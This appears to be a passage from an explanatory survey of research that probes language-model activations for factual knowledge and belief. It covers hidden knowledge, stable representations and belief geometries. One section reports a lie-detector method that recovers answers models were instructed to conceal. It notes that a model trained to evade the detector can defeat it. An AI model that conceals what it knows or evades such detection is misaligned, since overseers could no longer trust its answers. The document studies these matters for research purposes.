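A method that searches for a property held by exactly one statement in each pair could find truth, but it could also find another property, such as whether a particular character in a story would agree with the statement. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues questioned whether such methods find knowledge or just the most prominent feature of the text. Also in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann objected that truth probes could fail on changes as simple as negating the statements.

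Mallen, Belrose and colleagues later trained "quirky" models to answer falsely in some contexts, so that the output would differ from the correct answer. Probes could still read the correct answer when the model gave a false one, so they were not merely copying the output. The researchers could check this because they had chosen the errors.

### Answers that a model holds but does not give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models hold more factual knowledge than they express. They measure knowledge of a question by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one:

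K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

If a question has one correct answer and four wrong ones, and the correct answer scores higher than three of the wrong ones, K is 0.75. K depends on the scoring method. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it produces an answer or judges it true. Internal scores can use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

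The experiment used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear classifier trained on about 2,000 other questions.

In all three models, the classifier found more knowledge than any of the external scores tested, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Letting the classifier choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by 12% relative to the model's default answer. Accuracy would have improved by a further 40% if the model had produced the correct answers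 that the classifier ranked first.

Part of the gap could arise because the classifier was trained, while the external scores used fixed rules. The classifier may have learned from other questions what correct answers tend to look like, for instance that some record labels sign many more musicians than others, though it can't have learned the tested facts from those questions. The tested facts came from Wikidata, a public database, so people had already written them down, and they may well have appeared in the model's training text.

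### Recognizing a concealed answer

A model may also give a wrong answer because its instructions or training lead it to conceal the right one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* adapts a forensic technique in which an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of the crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger response to the true one. The paper's method records the model's activations for each option of a multiple-choice question and compares them with a pattern that separates correct from incorrect options on questions the model answers honestly. It treats the option that best fits the pattern as the one the model recognizes as correct.

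When eight models from five families were told to answer wrongly, the method found the correct option with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the options) of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 by chance. On questions that the models could not answer honestly, accuracy was only 0.28 to 0.40.

With two options instead of four, a probe could find the correct answer by reading the model's lie and picking the other option. One such probe scored 0.985, but its score fell to chance when the experimenter trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The recognition method passed the same test.

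Some evidence suggests that models use the recognized information. Adding the pattern to a wrong option's activations made one Gemma model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. An experiment that removed the pattern did not show that the model depends on it.

The method also gave a different result for models that had undergone unlearning, training meant to remove knowledge of a subject. In one Gemma model, recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions it had never been able to answer. This helps distinguish concealed knowledge from lost knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a model lost the knowledge or never had it. Retraining may bring back knowledge that the method no longer detects, and a model trained to evade the method can defeat it. Several of the test models came from a single training run, so the exact numbers may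 not be very stable.

The test also does not distinguish truth from informed opinion, because the correct option on an exam question is nearly always the one well-informed writers would choose.

### Do correct answers have stable support?

A model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rephrases it. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes in a model's activations are associated with such failures. They used 16 models and varied the wording, format, context and language of 4,411 factual and mathematical items to create 76,766 queries.

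The stability score measures how far an item's activations just before the answer moved from those for the original question. The calculation removes any shift that all items shared, then divides the remaining distance by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. If the result is d, the score is 1/(1 + d), so an item scores 0.5 when its remaining distance equals the typical distance. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.407, which corresponds to a movement of about 1.5 times the typical distance.

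Among items that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly in their original form, it answered those with high stability with 83.8% accuracy on kinds of variation not used to calculate the stability score, compared with 66.3% for those with low stability. Larger models weren't always more stable. From the 14-billion to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 0.784 to 0.811, but stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

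Familiar facts could have more stable representations and also be easier to answer questions about, so the association between instability and errors doesn't prove that instability causes the errors. Stability also isn't a sign of truth, because a myth that people repeat in many languages and contexts could have a very stable representation.

### Searching for belief states in Gemma

In the controlled experiments with hidden Markov models, researchers knew the correct belief state for every sequence and could train probes to find it. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for similar structures in Gemma-2-9B, where nobody knows the hidden states in advance.

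Any belief about three hidden states corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of one layer into 16,384 features, grouped features with related directions, and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Thirteen groups looked promising. In a small network trained on five known processes, the same procedure had recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61.

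A triangle can also appear when each feature covers a different kind of context, without representing uncertainty between them. The predictive test was therefore whether a position in the triangle predicts next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed for positions either near the corners or in the interior, while none of three randomly assembled groups did.

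One of the five groups also did well when Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner. It scored 0.419, the highest of any group, though a random group reached 0.358. The group seems to track grammatical person, with corners for third-, first- and second-person text.

The group's passing both tests is only limited evidence for a belief state. The group passed the predictive test near the corners but failed it in the interior, where a position would represent uncertainty between the states. The judge also couldn't reliably recognize text from the second-person corner. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and thinks confirming them would require natural text with known hidden states.

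Even if the result were confirmed, it would concern "belief states" only in the technical sense. Grammatical person constantly affects word choice, so tracking it obviously helps prediction.

### When does a representation count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein draw on experiments that reveal the limits of relying on any one of their four standards for belief. Applying all four is more demanding, but a representation of informed opinion could still do well:

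| Standard | Evidence from language models | How a representation of informed opinion could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | a classifier finds correct answers that the model doesn't produce | informed people are usually right |
| coherence | early truth probes could fail on negated statements | people who accept a statement usually reject its negation |
| uniformity | a recognition pattern fitted to one set of exam questions scores 0.815 and 0.900 on two others | the same reading rule could work for many subjects |
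| use | adding the recognition pattern sometimes changes the answer | opinions help predict what people write |

The most informative cases are those where the model has evidence against the prevailing opinion. If its training text included thousands of fishkeepers' diaries, and every writer who mentioned goldfish memory believed the myth, the diaries would give the model reason to reject it. A representation that matched the evidence in the diaries would look much more like the model's own belief than one that matched the writers' opinions. The accuracy standard covers questions the model ought to get right, so applying it here requires judging how much the model should have inferred from the diaries.

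Evidence that a model uses a representation has a similar complication, because the representation may be of someone else's opinion. Asked how long a goldfish's memory lasts, a model might write "three seconds" when continuing a comedian's joke and "months" when continuing a vet's answer. One belief about goldfish, together with information about the comedian and the vet, could account for both answers. But the model could also have separate representations of what comedians and vets say, with no view of its own. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a task in which neither speaker's opinion determines the answer, such as predicting what a goldfish does in an experiment.

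Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for the internal representation itself, so a model could behave as if it had a belief even if no probe had found a single representation that meets all of them.

### Facts without known answers

All the studies of factual knowledge had to test their probes on questions with known answers, which are usually about facts that somebody has recorded. A probe that works well on these questions might fail on facts that left no trace in the training data, and researchers couldn't detect the failure without knowing the answers.

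Suppose a historian wants to know who wrote an anonymous letter to a woman in 1743, and a language model's training text contains no evidence that favors any candidate over the others. A truth probe will still give a score to "her sister wrote it". Even a score of 0.9 may reflect only how often sisters wrote to each other, or how the probe responds to sentences of this form.

Researchers could test the probe on other letters whose authors became known only when an archive opened after the model's training. If the probe identified those authors better than general information about letter writers would allow, the training text must have contained some evidence about them. This would support using the probe on letters with similar evidence, but not on the letter from 1743. If the probe failed, the training text might have lacked evidence about the authors, the model might not have retained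 it, or the probe might not have detected it.
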